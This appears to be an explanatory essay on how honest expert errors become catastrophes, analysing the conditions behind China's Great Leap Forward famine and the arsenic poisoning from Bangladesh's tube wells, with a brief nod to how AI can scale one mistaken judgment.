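# How sincere expert errors became catastrophes: the conditions that recur, the checks that worked, and what AI deployment changes

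## What counts as a sincere expert error, and the five conditions to look for

A sincere expert error is a decision that experts or planners make honestly believing it will help, but that rests on a false belief about how the world works. Doctors, engineers, governments and aid agencies all make such errors. Most of these errors do little damage, but a few have killed or ruined very large numbers of people. Sociologists of accidents and critics of state planning have tried to explain how that happens. The subject is relevant to artificial intelligence because one AI system can repeat the same mistaken judgment for millions of people before anyone checks the results.

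### Error, fraud and gamble

The definition excludes malice, where harm is the purpose of the decision, and fraud, where the decision-maker knows that the claim behind it is false. Knowing gambles are harder to classify. Suppose a surgeon knows that one in ten operations of a certain kind fails, tells the patient so, and operates, and the operation fails. She had no false belief about the odds, so the failure was bad luck. If she had honestly thought the figure was one in a thousand, the same operation would count as a sincere error. If a carmaker's managers know that the brakes sometimes fail and ship the cars anyway, they are risking other people's lives, and nobody should call that an error.

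American rules on scientific misconduct draw nearly the same line. Federal regulations on publicly funded health research define misconduct as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism, and they exclude honest error. A finding of misconduct requires that the researcher acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. According to *Research Misconduct*, the law firm Foley & Lardner's summary of the rule as revised in 2024, "recklessly" means with "indifference to a known risk" of one of those offences. The carmaker's managers showed a similar indifference to a risk they knew about.

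The Office of Research Integrity's *Guidance on Honest Error* (2025) contains some practical tests. Did the mistake happen once, or was it part of a pattern across papers and grant applications? Did most of the errors favour the researcher's hypothesis? Could other researchers easily have made the same mistake in the same circumstances? Did the researcher take reasonable steps to correct the record?

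These tests also work fairly well for ministers and engineers, except the one about correction. A planner's sincere belief in a plan may lead them to press on and treat each failure as a reason to try harder. Persistence is therefore weak evidence of bad faith, and much weaker than hiding the figures.

People still disagree about what counts as a sincere error, partly because they confuse what someone believed with whether that person deserves blame. Philosophers usually hold that blame requires both control over the action and adequate knowledge, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) explains. They disagree about when to blame people for ignorance they could have remedied. *Ethics of ignorance* (Wieland, 2020) describes two rival views. Volitionists blame people for their ignorance only if they knew they had to inform themselves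 better, while attributionists blame them whenever the ignorance comes from a lack of moral concern.

Suppose an official approves a pesticide without asking what it does to farm workers, because the question never occurred to her. A volitionist would not blame her, but an attributionist would if she overlooked the question because she doesn't much care about farm workers. Her error is sincere on either view, because she honestly believed that the pesticide would help, but it may still be disgraceful.

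Many large disasters involve both honest belief and dishonesty, and the only workable way to classify them is to judge each decision separately, by date and by person. A decision counts as a sincere error if the people who made it believed it was right at the time, given what they had learned by then. If they later discover the harm and hide it, the concealment is a separate wrong. It matters to the history of the error mainly because it silences critics or falsifies reports that other people rely on. When a company knows something its regulator does not, only the regulator's error is sincere. A case counts as a sincere error if it began with honest belief, even if dishonesty prolonged it.

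### How an error grows

Competent people with good evidence will sometimes be wrong. On April 28, 1988, a Boeing 737 of Aloha Airlines lost an eighteen-foot strip of its fuselage at 24,000 feet over Hawaii. John Downer (2010), in *Anatomy of a Disaster*, traces the failure to beliefs that Boeing's engineers had good reason to hold. They thought that cracks grew slowly enough for inspectors to find them, and that any tear would stay within a small area of the metal skin. To test this, they pressurized and depressurized a half-section of fuselage 150,000 times, the equivalent of twice the aircraft's design life, and no major cracks appeared. But the test section was new, properly bonded, and kept in a dry laboratory. The Aloha aircraft was nineteen years old, the bonding between its metal sheets was faulty, and salt water had seeped into the gaps.

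Downer, a sociologist of technology, calls this an epistemic accident, meaning an accident caused by an assumption that proves false even though people had reasonable grounds for it. He argues that warning signs that look obvious afterwards may have been indistinguishable at the time from the ordinary irregularities of a working machine.

One person died on the Aloha flight. The pilots landed the aircraft, so investigators could examine it, and engineers then changed their methods for ageing fuselages. By 2010 nothing like it had happened again. But when a de Havilland Comet, an early jet airliner, crashed into the sea in 1954, investigators could not work out that its square windows concentrated stress at the corners, and within months a second Comet crashed from the same cause. A false belief keeps causing the same accident wherever people act on it, until somebody discovers that it is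 false. Downer contrasts this with the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which resulted from a rare combination of small faults that is unlikely ever to recur.

Experts err constantly, so an error by itself is a poor explanation of a catastrophe. We need to explain why nobody caught a few of those errors while they were small.

Barry Turner, a British sociologist who studied the reports of public inquiries into disasters in the 1970s, wrote that one person's single mistake rarely causes a disaster, because the person also needs time and the resources of large organizations (quoted at length in *Barry Turner*, Bills, Costello and Cattani, 2023). During what Turner called the incubation period, events that contradict accepted beliefs pile up, and people either miss them or explain them away. Organizations disregard complaints from outsiders. An orderly hierarchy makes matters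 worse because its staff carry out a mistaken instruction from near the top as efficiently as a sound one, which makes the error larger.

Turner thought warnings were usually available before a disaster, but Downer thinks that sometimes there were none. If Downer is even partly right, nobody can count on foresight, and a great deal depends on how soon people learn of the first harm and whether they can then stop what is causing it.

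### The five conditions

Five conditions make an error harder to catch early, or make it do more damage before anyone catches it.

| Condition | Meaning | Everyday example | Sign that it was present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centralized authority | One person or body can decide for everyone affected, and nobody else can refuse or do otherwise | A landlord sets the heating for a whole building from one locked thermostat | No region, firm or professional was free to do things differently |
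| Suppressed dissent | Those in charge punish or ignore people who see the error, or keep them from whoever decides | A passenger notices the wrong turn but has learned not to correct the driver | Someone objected early, and then lost a post, got no answer or never reached the decision-makers |
| Slow or distorted feedback | News of the harm takes long to reach those who decide and to move them to act, or the reports they get are false or selected | A pipe drips inside a wall for a year; a fuel gauge sticks at "full" | Years separate the first harm from the first correction, or official figures disagree with an outside count |
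| Irreversibility | Nobody can undo the harm, or the course of action, once the error comes to light | A homeowner fells an old tree to improve the view | Ending the policy did not end the damage or restore the losses |
| Scale | The number of people or places to which one decision applies before anyone knows its results | A cook salts soup for three hundred guests without tasting it | The full roll-out came before the results of any trial |

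Scale and centralized authority are easy to confuse. A respected textbook can spread one wrong treatment to thousands of hospitals without having authority over any of them, while a village head who rules on everything has authority over only a few people. For irreversibility, it is more useful to ask whether stopping the action would have stopped further harm than whether the harm could be undone, since every lethal error would meet the second test. A lack of recorded objections is weak evidence that everyone agreed, because people who fear punishment may not object on record.

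The conditions also reinforce one another. In the 1940s, the philosopher Karl Popper argued against attempts to remodel a whole society from a blueprint. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that he thought larger changes have larger unexpected consequences, and that reforming many institutions at once makes it too difficult to tell which change caused which effect. Scale therefore makes feedback harder to use. Central planning also concentrates power, and authoritarian rulers who are hostile to criticism lose the information they need to correct the plan. Popper preferred "piecemeal engineering", which meant changing one institution, watching what happens, and adjusting. But he failed to recognize the danger in a contemporary example, because at the time he took the early Soviet experiments for piecemeal reform.

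### Scott's four elements and practical local knowledge

The political scientist James C. Scott, in *Seeing Like a State* (1998), gave a well-known account of how plans to improve people's lives end in disaster. He argued that the worst episodes of state-led social engineering combine four elements, and that a full-fledged disaster needs all of them:

- **Administrative ordering of nature and society.** Officials replace varied local arrangements with standard ones that they can count and compare from the centre, such as land registers, permanent surnames or uniform villages. Scott calls the result legibility.
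- **High-modernist ideology.** Planners are supremely confident that science can supply a rational design for social life. Scott treats this as a faith that borrows the prestige of science without its scepticism.
- **An authoritarian state** that is willing and able to use force to carry out the design.
- **A civil society too weak to resist**, often after war, revolution or economic collapse.

In Scott's view, registers and ambitious planners don't do great harm on their own. Welfare states need registers, and planners who have to negotiate with organized citizens have often produced useful reforms.

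Tanzania is an example of this combination. Between 1973 and 1976, President Julius Nyerere's government moved about five million farmers and their families into new villages, with the decent aim of providing schools, hospitals, clean water and tractors. *Seeing One's Intellectual Roots* (DeLong, 1999), a review of Scott's book, repeats the book's account of the results. Some farmers ended up on poor soil. Others lived too far from their fields to watch the crops or control pests, and crowding people and livestock together encouraged cholera and animal epidemics.

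The farmers mostly had the practical knowledge that the planners lacked. Scott uses the Greek word *mētis* for knowledge that comes only from practical experience, usually of one place. His clearest example is the harbour pilot. A ship's captain knows navigation in general, but near a major port hands the vessel to a local pilot who knows that harbour's currents, sandbars and traffic. Much of what the pilot knows would be useless in the next port. In a Malaysian village where Scott lived, red ants were destroying the fruit of a prized mango tree. An elderly neighbour got rid of them by breeding their enemies, small black ants, in curled palm leaves that he laid at the foot of the tree. Scott concedes that the man would surely have used a cheap pesticide if the local shop had sold one.

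More broadly, Scott argues that formal plans depend on such knowledge even when planners ignore it. In a work-to-rule strike, employees nearly halt production by following the official rules exactly, since the rules leave out the improvisations that keep work going. A planner who forbids such improvisation therefore damages the plan as well as the people in it. DeLong complains that Scott hardly acknowledges Friedrich Hayek, who made the same case against central planning decades earlier.

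Scott's elements overlap with the five conditions but don't match them one for one. Administrative ordering makes scale possible, since a standard village plan lets one decision apply everywhere. It also distorts feedback, because official records, which Scott compares to abridged maps, show only the slice of life that interested the official. The coercive state supplies centralized authority. A weak civil society corresponds to suppressed dissent, and it also cuts off a source of news. Scott cites the economist Amartya Sen's argument that a free press and elections prevent famines, because without them rulers, who do not go hungry themselves, have little reason to learn of hunger or act on it. High modernism matches none of the five, but it helps explain where the false belief came from and why planners held it so confidently.

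Scott's four elements do not include feedback delay or irreversibility, and he says little about either, though his examples are full of both. His book begins with German foresters who replaced mixed woodland with single-species stands of spruce or pine. In DeLong's retelling, the owners grew richer for the first century or so, before poorer soil, storms and pests ruined the forests. This error did not require a dictator, because the trees grew slowly enough to hide the damage for generations. In his last chapter, Scott does advise planners to take small steps and prefer interventions they can easily undo, and he remarks that the schemes were so large that many missteps could not be repaired.

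He was also explaining the actions of states that could coerce their subjects. But a drug company, which has no police force, can also bring about several of the five conditions, and so can a welfare department in a democracy, which answers to voters.

### The six cases

The six cases are China's Great Leap Forward, the arsenic in Bangladesh's tube wells, the release of Nile perch into Lake Victoria, the drug thalidomide, the American swine flu vaccination of 1976, and Robodebt, an automated rule for Australian welfare debts. They come from different political systems and fields of expertise. The mix of conditions varies on purpose, because six cases like the Chinese famine could not show which condition mattered. A one-party state drove the Great Leap, while European doctors prescribed thalidomide without being forced to. Nile perch can't be recalled once they breed in a lake, but a debt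 notice can be withdrawn.

A check worked in two of the cases. American regulators kept thalidomide off the market through prior approval, which forbids an action until an independent body has agreed to it. The swine flu vaccination went ahead, but officials stopped it within weeks because of post-release monitoring, which looks for harm once an action has begun and can halt the action. Even with these two cases, the selection leans towards famous disasters, so it doesn't show how often the same conditions occur without causing great harm.

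Each case has to answer the same questions:

- What did the people who decided believe, on what evidence, and which belief was false?
- Who was free to refuse or to act differently, and did anyone?
- Who saw the error first, and what became of the warning?
- How much time passed between the first harm and an effective response, and were the reports in between true?
- What could nobody undo?
- How many people or places had the decision reached when the first results came in?
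- Which check stopped or limited the harm, or should have done so and failed?

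## China's Great Leap Forward and the famine of 1959 to 1961

The Great Leap Forward was a campaign to turn China from a poor farming country into an industrial power. In November 1957, Mao Zedong, the chairman of the Communist Party, announced in Moscow that China would overtake Britain within fifteen years, and he launched the campaign a few months later. It led to the deadliest famine on record, which killed between 16.5 and 45 million people from 1959 to 1961, most of them in the countryside.

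China's leaders wrongly believed that the new collective farms were producing far more grain than before, and that the country could therefore move workers out of the fields, feed growing cities and export the surplus. Harvests were in fact about to shrink. All five conditions were present, as were Scott's four elements. Economists have estimated how many of the deaths resulted from particular parts of the system.

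### From collective farms to famine

By the late 1950s Chinese peasants had lost their land, their wages and the right to keep grain at home. *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015) describes how they worked under constant supervision, ate in communal kitchens and could not move away. The government had also closed the grain markets, so a village whose harvest failed could get food only from the government.

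The Leap then took about 41 million people, a fifth of the agricultural labour force, out of farming between 1957 and 1958, according to *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations* (Fan, Xiong and Zhou, 2016). Some 17 million of them went into iron, steel and other heavy industry in the countryside, and 16 million moved to cities. Meanwhile, local officials were reporting miraculous yields, so Mao and his colleagues began to worry about what to do with the extra grain, and Mao proposed resting some of the land. The area sown with grain fell from 134 million hectares in 1957 to 116 million in 1959.

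Grain output per head held steady in 1958 and fell by about 15% in 1959. In a 2005 study summarised by Meng and colleagues, the economists Li and Yang attribute the fall to the weather, the loss of farm labour and the government's excessive collection of grain. In the autumn of 1959 the government nevertheless took more grain from the villages than it had the year before. Village stores ran out early in 1960, and deaths peaked in the following months. Survivors remembered communal kitchens that had served large meals and then suddenly had nothing. Hungry people ate unripe crops from the fields and the seed for the next planting, which helped make the 1960 harvest even worse.

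The government began to respond systematically in the summer of 1960. It sent workers back to their villages, cut urban rations and let families cook for themselves and grow sweet potatoes. It did not ship large amounts of grain into the countryside or start importing food until 1961. Deaths then fell from about 10.1 million in 1960 to 2.1 million in 1961, by Fan and colleagues' estimate, even though the villages had less grain per person in 1961 than in any of the previous three years. Most of the dying stopped soon after the policy changed, but people had been starving in some areas since 1958 and across the country since 1959.

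### Counting the dead

In 1981 the demographer Ansley Coale estimated that the famine killed 16.5 million people, the lowest of the usual estimates. In 1987 Judith Banister put the toll at 30 million, and in 2010 the historian Frank Dikötter put it at 45 million.

All such figures count excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected without the famine. Both the actual and the expected number of deaths are uncertain. The government played down the deaths at the time, and the surviving records are inconsistent. *Campaigning for Extinction* (Frank, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that the 1960 death rate is double the 1957 rate in provincial records but triple in county records.

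Estimates of the death toll also depend on how many people would have died anyway. Death rates had been falling through the 1950s, so the answer depends on which years a researcher treats as normal. China had roughly 640 million people, so lowering the assumed normal rate by one death per thousand adds almost two million to a three-year toll. Fan and colleagues use 1955 to 1957 as their normal years, and their yearly figures for 1959 to 1961 add up to about 16 million, at the bottom of the range of estimates. Meng and colleagues use an average of six years before the famine and five after it.

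### Why the most productive regions starved

Meng and colleagues found that falling harvests and heavy grain collection were not enough to explain the famine. After the government had taken its share of the 1959 harvest, the countryside still had an average of about 2,329 calories per person per day. That was almost three times the 804 calories they estimate would have kept a population of that age mix alive. The 804 figure may seem too low, but the average was also a quarter more than the 1,871 calories they calculated people needed for heavy labour and healthy child growth.

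So the food must have been distributed very unevenly. In ordinary years a province's grain output per head had no clear relation to its death rate, but during the famine death rates were higher in the provinces that produced more grain. In a market economy one would expect the reverse, because the places with the worst harvests can't afford to buy food from the others.

Meng and her co-authors trace the pattern to the rules for procurement, the compulsory delivery of grain to the state:

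1. Early in the year, planners estimated each region's coming harvest from its past output. Checking a harvest often took more than twelve months, so in practice they relied on figures at least two years old.
2. They subtracted what the region needed for food and seed, and claimed the rest. Productive regions therefore gave up a larger share of their grain.
3. The central government set quotas for the provinces, which divided them among prefectures, which divided them among counties.
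4. After the autumn harvest, each collective farm delivered its quota, even if the harvest had been poor and too little remained to eat.

To illustrate the effect, suppose two invented farming districts, the Valley and the Hills, have equal populations and each need 100 tons of grain to survive the year. Planners intend to leave each district 140 tons, but both harvests are 15% below expectations.

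| Tons of grain | Valley | Hills |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harvest | 300 | 200 |
| Quota, fixed in advance | 160 | 60 |
| Actual harvest | 255 | 170 |
| Left after delivering the quota | 95 | 110 |
| Needed to survive | 100 | 100 |

The same 15% loss is 45 tons in the Valley and 30 in the Hills. Because the quotas are fixed, each district bears its whole loss, and people starve in the Valley, which has the better land. Yet the two districts together keep 205 tons and need 200. If officials moved seven tons of quota from the Valley to the Hills, nobody would starve and the cities would still receive every ton they expected.

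To measure how much inflexible quotas contributed to China's famine, Meng and colleagues subtracted each province's actual production from their estimate of what planners would have expected. Between 1954 and 1964, death rates rose with the size of this shortfall. With no shortfall, their model predicts about 10.3 deaths per thousand people during the famine years, close to the 10.7 of the three years before. They conclude that the quotas account for 32 to 43% of the famine's deaths, depending on which other factors the calculation includes.

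Because Chinese harvest figures from these years may have been false, the three economists estimated their own. Using data from years outside the Leap, they worked out how grain output depended on temperature, rainfall, the suitability of the land, its area and the rural population. Their formula explained 93% of the variation in output. They then applied it to the Leap years, using weather-station readings that nobody had a reason to fake. To check the death records, they counted the people in the 1990 census born in each county in each year, since a severe famine leaves few survivors among those born around that time. Counties with good land and warm spring weather had unusually few of these survivors. When the economists used the government's output figures, as corrected after Mao's death, the mechanism explained 29 to 40% of deaths.

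The formula's remaining weakness is that it uses only weather, land and population, so it cannot account for villages where half the people had left to make steel. If the most productive provinces had also followed the Leap most zealously, the formula would overstate their harvests. The economists looked for signs of this and found that the productive provinces had, if anything, been less zealous.

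Fixed quotas also had a sensible purpose. Local leaders knew far more about their harvests than the central government did. They hid grain to keep it for themselves or their neighbours, and exaggerated their harvests when they wanted promotion. They had less reason to lie when the quota did not depend on that year's report. After the famine the government kept the system but cut procurement from almost 30% of output in 1960 to about 10% by 1965, which left villages more grain to fall back on when planners made mistakes.

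### Inflated harvests, and who knew

The old figures would have done less damage if officials had followed them with honest reports, but by 1958 honest reporting was dangerous. Zhou Enlai and Chen Yun, who ran economic planning, had argued for slower industrialization, and Zhou had openly debated this with Mao in 1956. At a series of party conferences in 1958, Mao attacked them as "rightist" conservatives until they confessed their mistakes. Pan Fusheng, the cautious leader of Henan province, lost his post, while Mao promoted enthusiasts. A purge in 1957 had already removed many of the statisticians who could have projected the 1959 harvest.

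Local officials then competed to report record yields, which they called "sputniks" after the Soviet satellite. In June 1958 a commune in Henan claimed a wheat harvest equal to about 15 tons per hectare. By September, Guangdong was claiming about 450 tons of rice per hectare. Fan and colleagues compare what 22 provinces reported for 1958 with later corrected figures and find that all 22 had exaggerated.

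| Province | Reported grain, 1958 (million tons) | Corrected figure (million tons) | Exaggeration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shandong | 50.0 | 12.3 | 308% |
| Guangdong | 30.0 | 10.3 | 192% |
| Henan | 35.1 | 12.7 | 177% |
| Sichuan | 45.0 | 22.5 | 100% |
| Jilin | 6.0 | 5.3 | 13% |

The leaders in Beijing knew that some of the harvest reports were exaggerated. In November 1958 Tan Zhenlin, the vice premier for agriculture, told Mao that, allowing for exaggeration, the grain harvest was 425 million tons, or 375 million at worst. The true figure was about 200 million. The leaders had no independent way to find out how far off they were. Markets were closed, so no rising prices could signal a shortage, and there was no free press, which Amartya Sen thinks would have prevented the famine. Local governments controlled the statistical offices. Xue Muqiao, who headed the national statistics bureau,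 advised provincial directors to report whatever pleased their leaders and to keep the real numbers in case someone asked for them later.

Career ambition may also explain why some provincial leaders handed over so much grain. The Politburo, the party's top body, had only about twenty members, most of them veterans of the revolution (Farley, 2011, *Displays of Loyalty*). A provincial leader had little hope of joining it, but an alternate member of the Central Committee, the larger body below it, could hope to become a full member. Kung and Chen (2011), in *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura*, reported that provinces run by alternate members gave up more grain than those run by full members, and that political rank alone explained about 17% of the excess death rate.

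The estimate that attributes 17% of the deaths to ambition is no longer safe to use. The *American Political Science Review*, which published it, warned in an *Expression of Concern* (2023) that the article may contain errors that make its "core findings unreliable", and that the original data are no longer available. The editors pointed readers to two 2014 papers that examine the problems. One of them, *The Emperor Strikes Back* (Kung, 2014), compares officials ranked just above and just below the line between full and alternate membership, and still finds that status affected how much grain they procured. The idea that ambition made the famine worse remains plausible. Meng and colleagues used Kung and Chen's data on political purges as one of five measures of zeal, but little in their result depends on it.

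The government exported grain because it believed the country had a surplus. Net grain exports reached 4.16 million tons in 1959, the highest of the 1950s and 1960s, and were still 2.66 million tons in 1960, when the famine was at its worst. The 1959 exports alone would have fed about 22 million people for a year at 1,871 calories a day.

Fan and colleagues tried to determine whether the central government did not know about the starvation or did not care, by comparing two flows of grain that different people controlled. The central government decided how much grain each province sent elsewhere or received. From 1958, provincial officials decided how much of the rest to sell back to their own villages, and they could draw on local granaries without telling Beijing. Officials who knew where people were starving, and wanted to help, should have sent grain to them.

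Fan and his co-authors conclude that provincial officials knew of the famine roughly two years before the central government understood it. In 1959 and 1960, the worse-hit provinces sold more grain back to the villages, and this holds for nearly every measure of how badly a province was suffering. In 1959 the central government, if anything, took more grain out of the worse-hit provinces, and it did not favour them until 1961.

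They also use this history to argue against the explanation based on fixed quotas. When floods struck in 1954, the government cut Hubei province's quota from 1.95 to 1.5 million tons and sent in grain. Procurement usually fell where harvests fell, except in 1959 and 1960. They argue that the system could adjust but lacked information in those two years. Meng and colleagues give the 1954 relief less credit because it did not match the size of the regional losses. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because everyone can see a flood, whereas a shortfall that local officials deny is discovered only when someone checks the harvest, and checking took over a year.

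A more serious limit of the comparison of grain flows is that it treats the absence of help as evidence of ignorance, which works only if the leaders would have helped had they known. If Mao was indifferent, that would explain the lack of help from the centre just as well. The comparison is still good evidence that provincial officials knew.

### The campaign against sparrows

Experts identified one of the Leap's errors, the campaign against sparrows, before anyone acted on it. In 1955 farmers complained to Mao that sparrows ate their grain, and he added the birds to a list of pests to eliminate, along with rats, flies and mosquitoes. Biologists objected, but Mao went ahead. Zhu Xi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, had pointed out that Frederick the Great tried to rid Prussia of sparrows in 1744, suffered outbreaks of insects, and ended up importing sparrows. Adult sparrows eat grain,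 but they raise their young largely on insects, which can make up 70 to 80% of a fledgling's diet.

In 1958 millions of people tore down nests, smashed eggs, shot at birds with slingshots, and banged pots and pans to keep sparrows from landing until they dropped from exhaustion. Official records put the number of sparrows killed at two billion, but VoxDev's *The Four Pests campaign and China's Great Famine* (2026) explains that researchers doubt this figure because local officials had an incentive to inflate it.

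Nobody had counted sparrows before the campaign, so Frank and colleagues estimated where they had lived. They used a standard ecological model, which compares birdwatchers' modern sightings with local climate, soil and elevation, to score each county on how well it suits sparrows. Counties with high scores had the most sparrows to lose. For harvests and deaths, they used county gazetteers, which are local histories published mostly in the 1990s, when nobody's quota or promotion depended on the figures. They then compared high-scoring with low-scoring counties before and after the campaign.

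Rice and wheat output in the two groups moved broadly in parallel before 1958, but the sparrow counties fell behind afterwards. A county one standard deviation higher on the score (a fairly typical difference between counties) lost an extra 5.3% of its rice and 8.7% of its wheat. Sweet potatoes, which grow underground where locusts do less damage, did not suffer in the same way, and output later rose most in the sparrow counties. This pattern fits insect damage better than drought. The researchers estimate that killing the sparrows caused about a fifth of the crop losses during the famine years.

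Procurement then made these losses deadlier. While their harvests fell, the sparrow counties received higher quotas, probably because planners expected a county without sparrows to produce more grain. In 1960 a county one standard deviation higher on the score had 3.3 more deaths per thousand people. Extended to the whole country, this comes to 1.95 million deaths, about 6.5% of the famine's death toll.

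The estimate for deaths is less certain than the one for crops. The effect is clear in 1960, but the average over 1958 to 1961 is too imprecise to distinguish from zero, except when the half of counties with higher sparrow scores is compared with the lower half. The national total also assumes that deaths rose linearly with the sparrow score. The 6.5% can't be added to the 32 to 43% for fixed quotas, because many people died from both causes, when insects destroyed their county's wheat and officials still collected the quota.

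In November 1959, when insects were stripping the leaves from city trees, the party secretary of the Academy of Sciences sent Mao a report on what sparrows ate. Mao read it, and by March 1960 he had decided to replace sparrows with bedbugs on the list of pests to be killed. By then the birds had almost vanished from most of the country. China reportedly imported 250,000 sparrows from the Soviet Union, though this is hard to confirm. Rice and wheat output in the sparrow counties did not return to near its old level until around 1964 or 1965, four or five years after the killing stopped.

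### Lushan, and the dispute over what Mao knew

The best chance to limit the famine came in July 1959, when party leaders met at Lushan. Peng Dehuai, the defence minister and a celebrated general, had toured the countryside that spring. He wrote Mao a private letter saying that peasants had lost their incentive to work, that too many had left the fields, and that officials under pressure to meet impossible targets were taking too much grain. Meng and colleagues say that he also feared a famine, while Fan and colleagues note that the letter never mentioned one under way. Peng had identified the main causes several months before the autumn procurement, early enough for the government to lower the quotas.

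Mao treated the letter as a challenge to his leadership and purged Peng. The conference declared the first year of the Leap a success. Local officials concluded that it was dangerous to report problems, and they went on reporting good harvests while people starved.

Some historians believe that Mao knew about the famine and accepted millions of deaths for the sake of industrialization, and a fair amount of evidence supports them. Mao knew that officials inflated their figures. In 1957 he had warned party members against "Stalin's mistake" of taking so much grain that peasants turned against the government, so he understood the danger. When a few reports of grain shortages reached the central government in 1959, it told local officials to solve the problem themselves. The sparrow report shows that unwelcome news about farming could reach Mao and that he could act on it within months.

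Fan and colleagues argue that Mao did not know how severe the famine was. The peasants were his political base, so letting them die would threaten his power. The famine did weaken him. Party members criticised him sharply at a conference in 1962, and his deputy, Liu Shaoqi, largely sidelined him for a time. Their best evidence is the cut in sown land, since no one who expected a famine would plant less grain. They also point to how Mao acted once the news reached him. On October 24, 1960, he learned of mass deaths in Xinyang, a prefecture in Henan where at least a million people had died. He sent colleagues to investigate other regions and asked his bodyguards to visit their home villages and report what they saw. Liu spent two months in his native Hunan early in 1961 and came back convinced of the famine's severity. Most of the Leap's policies ended soon afterwards.

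This evidence is much stronger for the start of the famine than for its worst year. The cut in sown land shows what Mao believed in early 1959, before most of the deaths. If the government was already sending workers back to the villages in the summer of 1960, someone near the top knew that the countryside was in serious trouble months before the news from Xinyang, though they may still have badly underestimated it. Meng and colleagues think the leaders may have been genuinely over-optimistic, and add that Mao and his followers were unwilling to believe reports of poor harvests. Many leaders at Lushan reasoned that if output had fallen, local officials must be enforcing the collective system too loosely.

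Whether the error stayed sincere therefore depends on the decision. Launching the Leap in 1958 was a sincere error, although Mao had already begun to punish people who doubted it. The procurement of autumn 1959 was probably sincere too, but much more blameworthy, because Mao had just purged the man who told him what was wrong. The evidence doesn't settle whether the error was still sincere in 1960. The provincial officials who reported good harvests while quietly returning grain to starving villages knew the harvests were bad, though many of them were frightened. After the famine, the government restricted reports of the deaths and blamed the weather and corrupt local officials, which was not an honest mistake either.

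## Arsenic in Bangladesh's tube wells

From the 1970s, aid agencies and the government of Bangladesh encouraged villagers to drink from shallow wells instead of ponds, because germs in the pond water were killing small children. The well water was almost free of germs, but in many places it contained arsenic, a natural poison with no colour, taste or smell, and tens of millions of people drank it. *Contamination of drinking-water by arsenic in Bangladesh* (Smith, Lingas and Rahman, 2000) calls this the largest poisoning of a population in history.

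The wells did so much harm mostly because arsenic poisoning takes years to cause symptoms and because many wells were in use before anyone tested one for arsenic. Nobody forced Bangladeshis to use them, whereas coercion caused much of the harm in the Great Leap Forward.

### Why people wanted wells

A tube well is a pipe about five centimetres wide, usually less than 200 metres deep, with an iron hand pump on top. People in the region had used a few of them since the 1940s. After Bangladesh became independent in 1971, UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, worked with the government's Department of Public Health Engineering to install them in large numbers. The planners believed groundwater was safe, and they were right about bacteria.

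UNICEF paid for up to a million wells, and villagers bought most of the rest. By the 1980s private suppliers were installing so many that UNICEF cut back its support. Atkins, Hassan and Dunn (2006), in *Toxic torts*, explain that people gladly spent their own money on wells because they were convenient and a status symbol. Smith and his co-authors reported that three-quarters of wells were privately owned, and Atkins and his co-authors later put the share at 90%. Estimates of the total run from 8.6 million wells by the 1990s to about 12 million a decade later.

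Central authority was therefore largely absent, and any family could refuse a well and keep using the pond. But this freedom didn't protect families, because they couldn't know they had a reason to refuse. Buyers could tell whether a pump worked and whether the water smelled, but they couldn't detect arsenic, and neighbours who had bought wells earlier still looked healthy, so buyers made millions of separate purchases in the same false belief that the water was safe.

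### Where the arsenic comes from

Arsenic occurs naturally in the young sediments of the Bengal delta. Most geochemists now accept that it dissolves into the groundwater where the sediment lacks oxygen, with the help of microbes that feed on buried plant matter. If they are right, the arsenic was already in the water and the wells exposed people to it. Under a rival theory, heavy pumping lowers the water table and lets in air, which breaks down minerals containing arsenic, so the pumps would have helped to contaminate the water.

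Most of the contaminated water lies between 10 and 100 metres down, and deeper wells are generally safe. The arsenic is also very patchy. *Throwing the Baby out with the Drinking Water* (Buchmann, Field and colleagues, 2019) cites an estimate that 88% of contaminated wells are within 100 metres of a clean one. Nobody can tell from the surface which wells are contaminated, so each well has to be tested.

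The standard water tests of the 1970s did not include arsenic. UNICEF's usual defence is that nobody had ever found arsenic in the kind of geological formation under Bangladesh. This defence is reasonable for the first wells but much weaker for those installed after 1983, when doctors in India began to see arsenic poisoning.

### From the first patients to a national response

Arsenic harms people slowly. The first visible signs are patches of discoloured skin and hard lumps on the palms and soles, which typically appear after about ten years. Skin cancer usually takes more than twenty. In northern Chile, where people also drank contaminated water, deaths from internal cancers kept rising for forty years after the heaviest exposure began. A contaminated well installed in 1975 might not have caused visible symptoms until 1985, and a doctor then had to link those symptoms to the water.

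| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1972 | UNICEF begins to fund tube wells in Bangladesh |
| 1983 | K. C. Saha, a dermatologist in Calcutta, identifies the first patients, from the neighbouring Indian state of West Bengal |
| 1987 | By this year, several of the patients identified have come from Bangladesh |
| 1992 | British geologists test groundwater in Bangladesh for 31 elements, but not for arsenic |
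| 1993 | The Department of Public Health Engineering finds arsenic in four wells in Nawabganj district |
| 1994 | Doctors in Bangladesh identify eight patients in the same area |
| 1997 | The World Health Organization (WHO) declares a major public health issue |
| 1998 | The World Bank approves a $32.4 million grant, and a national survey begins |
| 1999 | The government starts testing wells across the country |

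Twelve years passed between the first recognised Bangladeshi patients and the national testing campaign. For the first six, the evidence was in a clinic across the border in Calcutta. Although Bangladesh has much the same geology as West Bengal, nobody anticipated the same problem in Bangladesh until the WHO raised the possibility in 1993, according to *Nutritional Status among the Children of Age Group 5-14 Years*.

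The next six years are harder to excuse, because the government already knew that some wells contained arsenic. The British Geological Survey later noted that a groundwater survey reported in 1995 again left out arsenic. The early evidence may also have misled people by suggesting a small local problem. In a 1998 survey, only 4% of samples from Nawabganj, the district where the problem was first discovered, exceeded the national limit, compared with 96% in Chandpur.

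Suppressed dissent seems to have mattered little here, unlike in China, where Mao silenced Peng Dehuai. The warning about arsenic spread slowly, but neither Smith's team nor Atkins's reports that anyone suffered for raising it, and in 1995 the Indian scientist Dipankar Chakraborti convened an international conference in Calcutta to publicise it.

### How many people drank the water

The WHO recommends no more than 10 micrograms of arsenic per litre of drinking water, while Bangladesh allows 50. Smith and his colleagues estimated that between 35 and 77 million of the country's 125 million people were at risk. The upper figure is the whole population of the 42 affected districts, including many people whose wells were clean.

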